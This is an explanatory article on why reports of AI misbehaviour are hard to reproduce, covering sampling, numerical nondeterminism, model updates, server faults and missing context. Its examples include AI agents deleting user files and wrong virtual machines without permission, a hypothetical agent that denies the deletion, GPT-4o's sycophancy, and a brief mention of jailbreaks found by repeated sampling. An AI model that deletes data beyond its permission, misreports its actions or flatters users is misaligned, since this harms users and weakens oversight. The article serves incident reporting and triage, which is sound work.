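# Reproducibility as an obstacle to reporting AI misbehavior

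## What it means to reproduce a model's misbehavior

When someone reports that an AI system did something it should not, the developer will usually ask how to make it happen again. That request is routine for ordinary software but often hard to meet for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

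In a hypothetical case, a user asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and change files on a computer, to tidy a project folder. The work takes 60 turns, each a message from the user and a response from the agent. At the end, the agent deletes the user's research notes. When the user asks where the notes went, the agent replies that it deleted nothing. The user sends a copy of the conversation to the model's developer, where an employee gives the same model the same task, and this time it doesn't delete the files.

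Real agents have done much the same. In July 2026, several developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Anthropic's Claude destroyed a year of the professor's lecture notes. Claude admitted it, so the professor avoided the dispute that the hypothetical user faces.

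### Who files reports, and what triage does with them

Ordinary users, AI researchers and security specialists all report misbehavior, and there is no single place to send their reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those of developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, those of bodies that coordinate security reports, and public incident databases. The paper defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a hazard, while security professionals call them a vulnerability.

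The deletion case is an incident by these definitions, since the notes are gone. Three of the four developer channels in the comparison covered vulnerabilities, so the user would first have to work out where the report belongs. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know the channels existed. A user without that background would probably write to customer support. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, advises companies to keep vulnerability reports out of support channels, where staff may overlook or undervalue them. Some cases reach the public record through the press, such as the GPT-5.6 deletions, which the AI Incident Database lists as incident 1671 with four reports attached.

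Triage is the first review of incoming reports, which decides what the recipient rejects, sends back or investigates. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, tells reviewers to ask whether a report is in scope, whether it is credible and valid, and what priority it should get. It calls replicating the main claims "an important step", since a reported claim may be false. Enough detail to reproduce the problem counts in a report's favor, and screenshots and videos can support the written account but not replace it. A copied conversation has similarly limited value as evidence, since anyone can edit text before sending it. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* allows recipients to require a certain quality of report before they commit to acting, but urges them to be liberal in what they accept.

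Reports about AI need details that users may not think to give. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports need to include the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, because people use a model such as Claude through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most forms collect only the model's name. The employee who reran the deletion task may therefore have tested a different system from the one that deleted the notes.

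### Why software teams ask for steps

The practice of asking for steps to reproduce a problem comes from debugging. In Zeller's lecture slides *Tracking Problems*, the vendor first reproduces the problem, then isolates the circumstances, fixes the defect and delivers the fix. A rerun that fails in the same way shows that the fault is real and lets an engineer look for the cause by changing one thing and running the program again. After making a repair, the engineer can test it by repeating the same steps.

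*Debugging*, a textbook chapter by Ko, illustrates the search for a cause with a small program that should print the vowels in "abcdefg" but prints "a" instead of "ae". The engineer cuts the input to "abcde" and then to "ae", sees the same wrong output each time, and can conclude that the consonants don't cause the failure. Each step depends on the program failing consistently. If it failed on only one run in fifty, the engineer would learn almost nothing from a correct run after a cut, because the program might well have run correctly without the cut.

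*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) analyzes 466 survey responses from developers and users of three large software projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. Developers considered steps to reproduce the most important item in a bug report. The people who file reports knew this, and their ranking of what developers need correlated at 0.84 with the developers' own. But they also named steps to reproduce among the items that are hard to provide.

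Even conventional software has bugs that nobody can reproduce. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) cites an estimate that they make up about 17% of reported bugs. The paper examines 576 such reports from the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse and identifies 11 causes, including missing information and intermittent faults. One report described Eclipse deleting documents from a project's build path, the list of places where it looks for code, but gave no concrete steps and no logs. Developers marked it "WORKSFORME" and abandoned it without a fix.

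The value of reproduction steps may depend partly on who does the repair. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) gave 441 bug reports to an AI repair agent running on three different models. In a smaller experiment, they took 65 especially complete reports and removed one kind of information at a time. Removing the reproduction steps did not significantly lower the agents' success, but removing suggested fixes did. However, these bugs came with test suites for judging the repair, so somebody had already turned each failure into a repeatable check. Because a language model can write something different each time, an agent that repairs a bug on one attempt may fail on the next, so Bruno and colleagues ran each model three times on every report.

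### How a language model produces text

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The context includes earlier turns, stored memory, files, the results of commands, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer or business places before the conversation, often where the user can't see it.

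Suppose the agent in the deletion case has begun a delete command and the next token is the name of a folder. The model assigns a probability of 98% to "cache", a folder of temporary files that the user does want gone. It assigns 1.5% to "notes" and 0.5% to "home", which would remove all the user's files. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. The agent deletes the cache if the number is below 0.98, the notes if it is between 0.98 and 0.995, and the home folder if it is higher. In 100 runs from this point, the agent will on average delete the right folder 98 times and a wrong one twice. The input is identical in every run, and only the random number differs. Setting a seed fixes the random numbers and can in principle repeat a draw, but numerical noise in the service may still change the result.

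Temperature is a setting that controls how random sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token. For the three folders, this gives the following:

| Next token | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
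| "cache" | 100% | 99.97% | 98% | 83.7% |
| "notes" | 0% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 10.4% |
| "home" | 0% | 0.003% | 0.5% | 6.0% |

In this example, an employee who sets the temperature to zero to make tests more consistent also eliminates the failure they are investigating. At a temperature of 2, the agent picks a wrong folder about one time in six.

Each sampled token becomes part of the context for every later token, so a single one can change the rest of a session. The agent's denial is also sampled and has its own probability. If the agent deletes a wrong folder in 2% of runs and denies it in half of those, the full sequence that the user reported occurs in only 1% of runs.

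Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a given input produces a given behavior in a single sampled output. They found many inputs for which it was above zero but below 1%. Some were jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model produce what its safeguards should block) that seemed not to work until the researchers sampled them repeatedly. If the employee reruns the deletion task once, they should expect a clean result whether the probability is zero or 2%. Small probabilities still matter to a developer whose model handles many requests. At a probability of one in 10,000, a million sessions like this one would produce about 100 deletions.

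### Three meanings of "reproduce"

A developer who asks a user to reproduce a failure could be asking for any of three things. The first is exact replay, which means getting the same output, word for word, from the same input. The second is the recurrence rate, which is the share of repeated runs, under stated conditions, in which the behavior appears. The third is confirmation of occurrence, which is evidence that the model produced the reported output once, whether or not anyone can get it again.

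Now suppose the developer has the full context of the deletion case and the right snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model. The employee reruns the last turn. The agent words its answer differently and clears the cache, so exact replay fails, as it often would even for a harmless answer. The employee then runs the last turn 200 times, and the agent deletes the notes in four of those runs, a recurrence rate of 2%. Finally, the employee searches the company's stored records and finds the command that deleted the notes, at the time the user gave, followed by the agent's denial. The report's central claim is therefore true, even though exact replay failed and the recurrence rate was low.

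The 2% figure comes from holding the first 59 turns fixed and rerunning only the last. If the employee started again from the first message, the agent would write 60 new responses, and it might issue no delete command or several. Two engineers could correctly measure quite different rates for the same failure if they reran it under different conditions, so it matters that the conditions are stated.

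These meanings also serve different purposes. The stored records show whether the deletion happened, but they can't show whether a repair works. To test a repair, the developer needs the recurrence rate before and after the change. A rate of 2% shows that the model can delete the notes, but not whether it did so in this user's session. In a program that behaves the same way every time, one successful replay serves most of these purposes. Reviewers used to such programs can easily conclude from a failed rerun that the report is false.

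OpenAI's response to complaints that GPT-5.6 had deleted files shows that a developer can give users useful information without an exact replay or a rate. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on the company's coding agent Codex, on "a handful of reports" that the company had investigated. The deletions most commonly happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can touch. The model tried to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that holds the folder's location, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. The statement includes no rate, but users could act on it by restoring the sandbox.

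According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI's published safety documentation for the model also describes a related event from the company's internal use. An agent had permission to remove three named virtual machines. It could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking.

### Provoked and spontaneous failures

How easily a failure recurs depends partly on how it came about. Someone writing a jailbreak can select for high recurrence by rewording it after each refusal and reporting only the version that works nearly every time. The user who lost the notes had one session, was not looking for a failure, and does not know which of the 60 turns mattered.

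Two measures that Jones and colleagues define help to make the difference precise. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. They generated large sets of requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and found that this maximum grew in a predictable way as the number of requests rose. An attacker with time to try many inputs benefits directly from that growth. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one bad output appears when the model answers each of n inputs once:

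1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the elicitation probability of one input. This is closer to the situation of ordinary users taken together. If 1,000 people run sessions that each carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deletion, the chance that at least one of them loses files is about 63%. Yet a single rerun of any of those sessions, the unlucky one included, has only one chance in a thousand of showing the deletion.

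A researcher can turn a chance failure into one that can be provoked deliberately. Near the start of their reporting form, Longpre and colleagues ask a related question, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. In the deletion case, a researcher might look for a sentence that, when placed in one of the project's files, makes the agent delete the notes on most runs. That would give the triage team the reliable steps it needs. But the search takes skill, many runs and disposable files, and the person who filed the report may have none of these. Even a successful search would only measure how the agent behaves when it reads that sentence. The developer would still not know how often the agent deletes notes when people only want a folder tidied.

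## Randomness, updates and faults in the service that runs the model

A developer who has the whole conversation and the right model may still get different text when rerunning it. Sampling causes much of this variation, but output also varies at temperature zero because the service that runs the model doesn't always do its arithmetic in the same order. Over weeks or months, the developer may also update or withdraw the model, and servers can develop faults that affect only some requests. The person who files a report can see almost none of these causes.

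### How rounding changes a response

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. The answer depends on where it starts:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

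In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but in floating point it may not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a short program that shuffled the same eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals.

A language model computes a score for each possible next token by adding long lists of numbers, then turns the scores into probabilities. Rounding errors in these sums are usually far too small to matter, but they can decide the outcome when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the agent in the deletion case runs at temperature zero, its next word will be either "move" or "delete", and the computer rounds each sum to three significant digits. The score for "move" is 1,010, and the score for "delete" is the sum of 1,000 and four 4s. If the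 computer starts with 1,000 and adds the 4s one at a time, it rounds back to 1,000 at every step, and the agent moves the files. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 16, then rounds 1,016 to 1,020, and the agent deletes them.

The order of addition depends on how busy the service is. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are efficient only when they do many calculations at once, so the service groups requests from different users into a batch. The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with the example of a chip that has two processing units and a row of four numbers to add. If the row is alone in the batch, the software splits it to keep both units busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four rows, both units have enough work without splitting, and each row is added from left to right,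 as ((a + b) + c) + d. The user's request is the same in both cases, and only the number of other requests differs.

The calculations that a model uses to produce text don't normally depend on which processor core finishes first, although many engineers had blamed the noise on this. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, every result matched to the last bit. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same output. To recreate an output, a developer would therefore need to know what else the server was processing at each step, as well as what the user typed.

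To find out how much this affects real text, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The temperature was zero and each response ran to 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times, so someone trying to reproduce even that one would have failed more than nine times in ten. All the responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

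That experiment used a single prompt, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern across many prompts in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 chatbot requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then ran them again with six requests arriving every second, so that the batches varied. Both runs produced 512 tokens per request. In the 80 cases they plot, the two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first differing token, though, most pairs had almost nothing in common. A 60-turn agent session has many thousands of tokens where two runs can diverge, and an early difference may also change which commands the agent runs and what it reads next.

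Numerical noise makes exact replay unlikely, but it may have little effect on the recurrence rate. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities, using four models that each fit on one GPU. They found significant variation for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less for tokens close to 0 or 1. In the deletion case, the token "notes" had a probability of 1.5%, so sampling rather than rounding explains why the employee's rerun didn't repeat the deletion. Even if noise raised that probability to 1.6%, the expected number of deletions in 1,000 runs would only go from 15 to 16.

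At temperature zero, however, a tiny change in probability can change the model's choice when two options are nearly tied. Eight of the 1,000 Feynman responses said "New York City" even though the temperature was zero. If those words had been the start of something harmful, an employee who ran the prompt once at that setting would have had a 99.2% chance of missing it. The noise can also affect test scores. Zhao and colleagues cite research on commercially hosted models that found differences of up to 70% between the best and worst task outcomes across runs with supposedly fixed settings.

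### What it costs to make output repeatable

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order however many requests are in the batch. With this switched on, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical. Developers of open-source serving software, including vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the method, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

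Producing repeatable output is slow, because the software can no longer pick the fastest way to divide up each calculation. It also slows down people who don't need it, because requests in a batch go through the same calculations, and if one requires repeatable output, they all have to use the slower method. Two systems published in 2026 try to avoid this.

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues presented in January, generates text in the ordinary fast way and then checks it. At intervals, it recomputes a fixed number of recent tokens in a batch of constant size, so that numbers are always added in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the system replaces it with the recomputed one, discards everything after it, and continues from there. Users only receive text that has passed the check. More than half of requests needed no correction.

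CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues published in August, processes each prompt separately, then generates responses in a batch fixed at 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties the random numbers to the request. In an ordinary service, a request that moves to a different place in the batch can receive different random numbers, so the same seed may not repeat a draw even when the probabilities are identical.

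The following table gives results from individual speed tests. Throughput is the number of tokens that a service produces per second.

| Method | Tested by | What the test measured | Ordinary service | Repeatable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant | Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short responses | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Batch-invariant | Gond and colleagues | Throughput with 11 requests, one of which needs repeatable output | 931 tokens | 415 tokens |
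| LLM-42 | Gond and colleagues | The same | 931 tokens | 911 tokens |
| Batch-invariant | Zhao and colleagues | Time to generate one token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |
| CoRun | Zhao and colleagues | The same | 19.4 ms | 32.6 ms |

The slowdown from making output repeatable varies a lot with the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's batch-invariant mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% when every request needed repeatable output. Zhao and colleagues, who tested larger models on vLLM, report losses of up to 74%. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than the batch-invariant mode's, with the smallest gains on a workload that ended with only one request running. CoRun suits large batches of tests better than a chat service with few users, because a nearly empty batch is mostly dummy tokens.

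Zhao and colleagues tested whether CoRun's output was repeatable by running 32 prompts individually and then together on each of three models. Every pair of responses matched, but none was longer than eight tokens, and the Feynman responses didn't diverge until token 103. Their mathematical argument for repeatability is better support than the test, but it assumes that the model, hardware, software and division of work between chips all stay the same, and they claim repeatability only under those conditions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can significantly change a model's responses. A developer who wants to replay a conversation from six months ago may therefore also need the server hardware used at the time.

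Repeatable output also has to be switched on before the failure occurs. LLM-42 leaves it off by default and lets customers turn it on for individual requests, because Gond and colleagues expect only a few tasks, such as audits and software tests, to need it. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder has no reason to turn it on. If an employee turns it on afterwards, every rerun will give the same response, but it may not be the one the user got. To replay unexpected failures exactly, the developer would have to run every request this way and store its seed. That would slow down the whole service for the sake of a small number of investigations.

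### Which settings outsiders can control

Commercial interfaces give programmers some control over these sources of variation. OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each response that helps show when the company has changed the set-up behind the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 2024 documentation promised only "mostly consistent" output even with the same seed.

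In 2025, Google's interface for its Gemini models accepted a seed and a temperature, but its documentation described repeatability as a best effort. Anthropic's interface accepted a temperature but no seed, and its documentation warned that output could vary even at a temperature of zero. OpenAI's reasoning models of that year, which work through a problem before answering, accepted only the default temperature. All three companies let programmers request a particular version of a model by name. This is probably the most useful control for someone filing a report, because it at least ensures that two people are testing the same model.

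Newer settings can matter as much as the older ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an effort setting that determines how long the model reasons. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium on March 4 and reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints. Two users who never changed the setting, one in February and one in March, could have got different behavior from the same model, and a report that gave only the model's name would not have explained why.

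People who use a chatbot through its website or app usually can't set a seed or a temperature, and the name on the screen may refer to several versions of the model.

### What a repeatable output can hide

Rerunning the agent with the same seed repeats the same random draw. Suppose that the employee's seed gives 0.40 in the deletion case, where any number below 0.98 makes the agent correctly clear the cache. The agent will then clear the cache on every rerun. With a seed that gives 0.985, it will delete the notes every time. Someone who saw only one of these results might conclude that the agent was safe, or that it always deleted notes, when the true rate of wrong deletions is 2%.

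Joshi and colleagues use this kind of problem to argue against all deterministic inference, in which the same input always gives the same output. They hold that a language model represents a range of possible responses, so a tester who looks at only one response per prompt will misjudge it. They report that dangerous but rare outputs, including successful jailbreaks, appeared only when they took many samples and varied the prompts. They also warn that an exploit found in a deterministic system will work every time.

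They are right about testing each prompt once at temperature zero, as the jailbreaks that Jones and colleagues found through repeated sampling also suggest. But the argument is much weaker against repeatable arithmetic, which doesn't require a temperature of zero or a single seed. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun with sampling on, at a temperature of 0.6. With a system like that, the employee could run the last turn of the deletion case with 200 different seeds and expect about four wrong deletions. The employee could estimate the recurrence rate from the 200 runs, then replay each wrong deletion exactly so that the engineer could study what set it off.

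Joshi and colleagues concede part of this. They distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise and accept that bit-for-bit repeatability is valuable for debugging, some audits, and checking that an update hasn't broken anything. As a general goal they prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, in which the frequencies of different outcomes stay stable from one set of runs to the next. A triage team with that goal would ask for a recurrence rate rather than an exact replay. Their warning about exploits is fair, but a jailbreak that works every time is also the easiest kind to report and to use for testing a fix.

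### Models that change or disappear

Developers often update a model without changing its name, and Joshi and colleagues note that these updates may be unannounced. Anyone who reruns a prompt after such an update is testing a different model.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known example. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and by April 25 all users had the new version. It was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. Users posted screenshots of it praising terrible business ideas and, in one case, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI wrote that it could also encourage anger and impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

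After that, typing the same question into the model with the same name would probably have produced an ordinary answer. Within about four days, a true report had become impossible to reproduce by rerunning the question. Nobody seriously doubted the screenshots, because so many people had complained at once and OpenAI still had both versions to compare. A person who noticed something rarer in those four days, such as a single dangerous instruction in a long conversation, would not have had many other users to back them up.

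Sycophancy fell when OpenAI rolled back the update, which is good evidence that the update caused it, although the earlier change to the system prompt makes the comparison less clean. Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked positive, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they couldn't point to a measured failure, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

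Programmers can avoid silent updates by requesting a dated snapshot, but only until the developer retires it. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a publicly released model. Once a model is withdrawn, outside researchers can't rerun anything on it to check an old report, however good their notes are. Only the company's own staff might still be able to, because Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

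Some reporting programs, including Microsoft's, require a fault to appear on the latest version. This makes sense for conventional software, because engineers repair the current version and often know which change removed an old bug, but it is harder to justify for a language model. An update can unintentionally make a failure more or less frequent, and someone who sees a few clean runs on the new version can't tell whether the failure is gone or was always rare. Businesses may also still be using the older snapshot in their own products.

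### Faults that affect only some requests

A dated snapshot fixes the model's weights but not the servers that run it. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's responses worse for some users. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's explanation. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

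The first fault was a routing error. From August 5, the service sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer conversations. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. At the peak on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

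Whether anyone could reproduce the problem depended on how they reached the model. On Amazon's cloud service, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's, it affected fewer than one in 250,000. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's request went to a wrong server, their follow-up messages would probably go there too. That user could see one bad response after another and reasonably conclude that the model had got worse. An employee who tried the same prompt in the first weeks would have had a more than 99% chance of reaching a healthy server and seeing nothing wrong. Repeating the test in the same session would hardly have helped, because the later requests would probably have gone to the healthy server too.

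On August 25, a configuration mistake on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to corrupt output. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, English answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code sometimes contained obvious errors. The mistake affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The remaining fault was in the software that selects each token, and it was the hardest to diagnose. To save time, that software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens before sampling from them. Under some batch sizes and configurations, the method could lose the most likely token. In the deletion case, losing "cache" would leave only "notes" and "home". Their probabilities of 1.5% and 0.5% would rescale to 75% and 25%, and the agent would be certain to delete the wrong folder.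 On the next request the fault might not occur, and the chance of a wrong deletion would fall back to 2%.

In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, unaware that it also hid this fault. They removed the workaround on August 26, 2025, believing that they had fixed the cause. McAllister reports that the fault then came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Switching on those tools to investigate the fault could therefore make it disappear. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

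Users' reports seemed to contradict each other because three faults overlapped, each with its own symptoms and each affecting different models and platforms at different rates. One person might complain about stray Chinese characters and another about generally poor answers, while a third saw no change, and all three could have been describing their experience accurately. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic had no system for matching them with recent changes to its servers, and staff did not immediately suspect the routine change made that day.

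Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because they weren't sensitive enough. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer counts the run as a success. The company also wasn't running quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers used, where the routing error was, though it has since said that it will.

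Privacy controls further slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers often couldn't examine the responses that people were complaining about. These limits protect users, and removing them for everyone to make debugging easier would be a poor trade. But with them in place, a complaint on social media without the conversation attached may give the developer almost nothing to examine, even if the developer has a record of the exact exchange.

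Anthropic didn't always wait to reproduce a fault before acting. It reversed the change to token selection for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, added on September 12 that one of the issues had also affected Opus 3, and Anthropic reversed the change for that model the same day. It then reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers had not managed to reproduce the fault on that model. Relatively little is lost if reversing a recent change turns out to be unnecessary, so a developer can do it on weaker evidence than it would want before retraining a model.

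A similar problem arose in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic traced the complaints to the lower effort setting, an addition to the system prompt, and a bug introduced on March 26. Engineers had meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

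At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. This was partly because, for the March bug, employees were using a slightly different version of the product from the public. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the software displayed the model's reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also could appear only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It now plans to have more employees use the exact public version, and it credits the fixes to users who sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

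## Conversation history, system prompts and other context missing from a report

Even with the right snapshot on a healthy server, a rerun is a different test if the model receives different text. People who report a failure often paste only their last message and the answer, but the model had usually received much more. The missing text can include a company's instructions, details saved from other chats, web pages and the model's own earlier replies. The person filing the report may be able to see only some of it.

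### What the model read and what the user can see

In the deletion case, suppose the user's last message was "Great, now clear out whatever we don't need", which doesn't name a folder. The agent interpreted it using the 59 earlier turns, its system prompt, the project's files and the output of the commands it had run. An employee who pastes that message into a new session will probably get a clarifying question.

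| What the model may have read | What the user can usually see or save |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Earlier turns in the same chat | The visible text, which the user can copy |
| Memory from other chats | A summary that may leave things out |
| Uploaded files and project folders | The user's own copies, which may have changed since |
| Search results | Links to some pages, but not the exact text the model received |
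| Output of tools and commands | Often visible in coding agents, less often in chat apps |
| The model's reasoning | A summary, or nothing |

Some companies publish part of this context. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company releases one version of the core system prompt for each current model, uses that version only in certain chats without web search, and keeps the rest private. Updates to these prompts don't apply to Anthropic's API. An outside researcher who tries to reproduce reported behavior through the API therefore has to add a system prompt by hand, and may not be able to get the right one.

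Memory is harder to reconstruct because it differs from one user to the next. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the chatbot may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may be incomplete. A list of sources may also appear below a response, though it may not show everything that shaped the response. OpenAI leaves this list out when a user shares a conversation through a link, so the employee who opens the link sees what looks like a complete conversation, with no sign of, for example, an old email that influenced the answer.

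ChatGPT's memory also changes over time, so even the same user may be unable to recreate the conditions a week later. The failed conversation itself becomes a past chat, so if the user complained about the answer and then tried again in a new chat, the model might have a memory of the complaint. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, so the relevant text could be gone by the time a late report arrives.

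Users can roughly check whether memory contributed to a failure. ChatGPT offers temporary chats with an "Unpersonalized" option, which ignores existing memories and custom instructions. If a failure happens regularly in ordinary chats and never in unpersonalized ones, memory is a likely cause. If the failure happened only once, its absence from an unpersonalized chat is much weaker evidence, because it could be due to chance.

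Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and developers often withhold it. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, OpenAI's GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions, and Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries. In an agent session, the missing reasoning may have shaped later steps as well as the reply it came with. Claude Code, for example, became forgetful in the spring of 2026 because a bug deleted its older reasoning.

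### How two runs of a conversation drift apart

Suppose an employee has the system prompt, the memory and the original files, and restarts the deletion task from the first message. If the model's first reply differs from the original, the probabilities for everything after it change too.

Now suppose that the agent can only delete the notes if it has already made three particular choices. At turn 12 it moves the notes into a folder called "scratch". At turn 30 it describes that folder as temporary, and at turn 48 it proposes clearing out everything temporary. Each choice has a probability of 0.3, given that the agent made the previous ones. The probability that a fresh run includes all three is

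0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. Even if the deletion were certain from there, the notes would survive more than 97 of every 100 fresh runs. If the agent then deletes them only 2% of the time, as in the earlier example, the chance for a whole run falls to 0.054%, or about one in 1,850. An employee who starts from a saved copy of the first 59 turns skips the three choices and faces only the 2%.

The user's side of the conversation is also hard to reproduce. The user's original messages may not make sense if the employee sends them again. For example, "Yes, go ahead with the cleanup" answers a proposal that the agent might never make in the new run. If the employee writes new messages to suit the agent's new replies, the conversation differs even more from the original.

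### Tests of multi-turn conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much results vary when a task arrives over several messages. They took 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the multi-turn version, a second language model plays the user, first asking how long it will be before the boy is ready and then supplying the other facts one message at a time. The researchers tested 15 models, with 10 runs per instruction in each of three settings, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations in all.

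The models performed 39% worse on average when the information came in pieces over several turns. When the researchers put the same pieces into one message as a list, the models' score was 95.1% of their score on the original instruction. So splitting the instruction lost little information, and most of the drop came from spreading it over several turns.

The variation between runs matters more for reproducibility. Laban and colleagues measured unreliability as the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on each instruction. Splitting the instruction across several messages lowered the 90th-percentile score by 16% on average but more than doubled the gap, to about 50 points out of 100. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two scores were 83 and 70 when the full instruction came in one message, and 71 and 20 when it was split. Two people who gave that model the same facts could easily have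 disagreed about whether it worked.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't solve this. It cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the full instruction came in one message, but the gap stayed at around 30 points over several turns, even when the model and the simulated user both ran at zero. In the version of the paper published at a 2026 conference, Laban and colleagues attribute the multi-turn gap to small early differences that cascade through the conversation.

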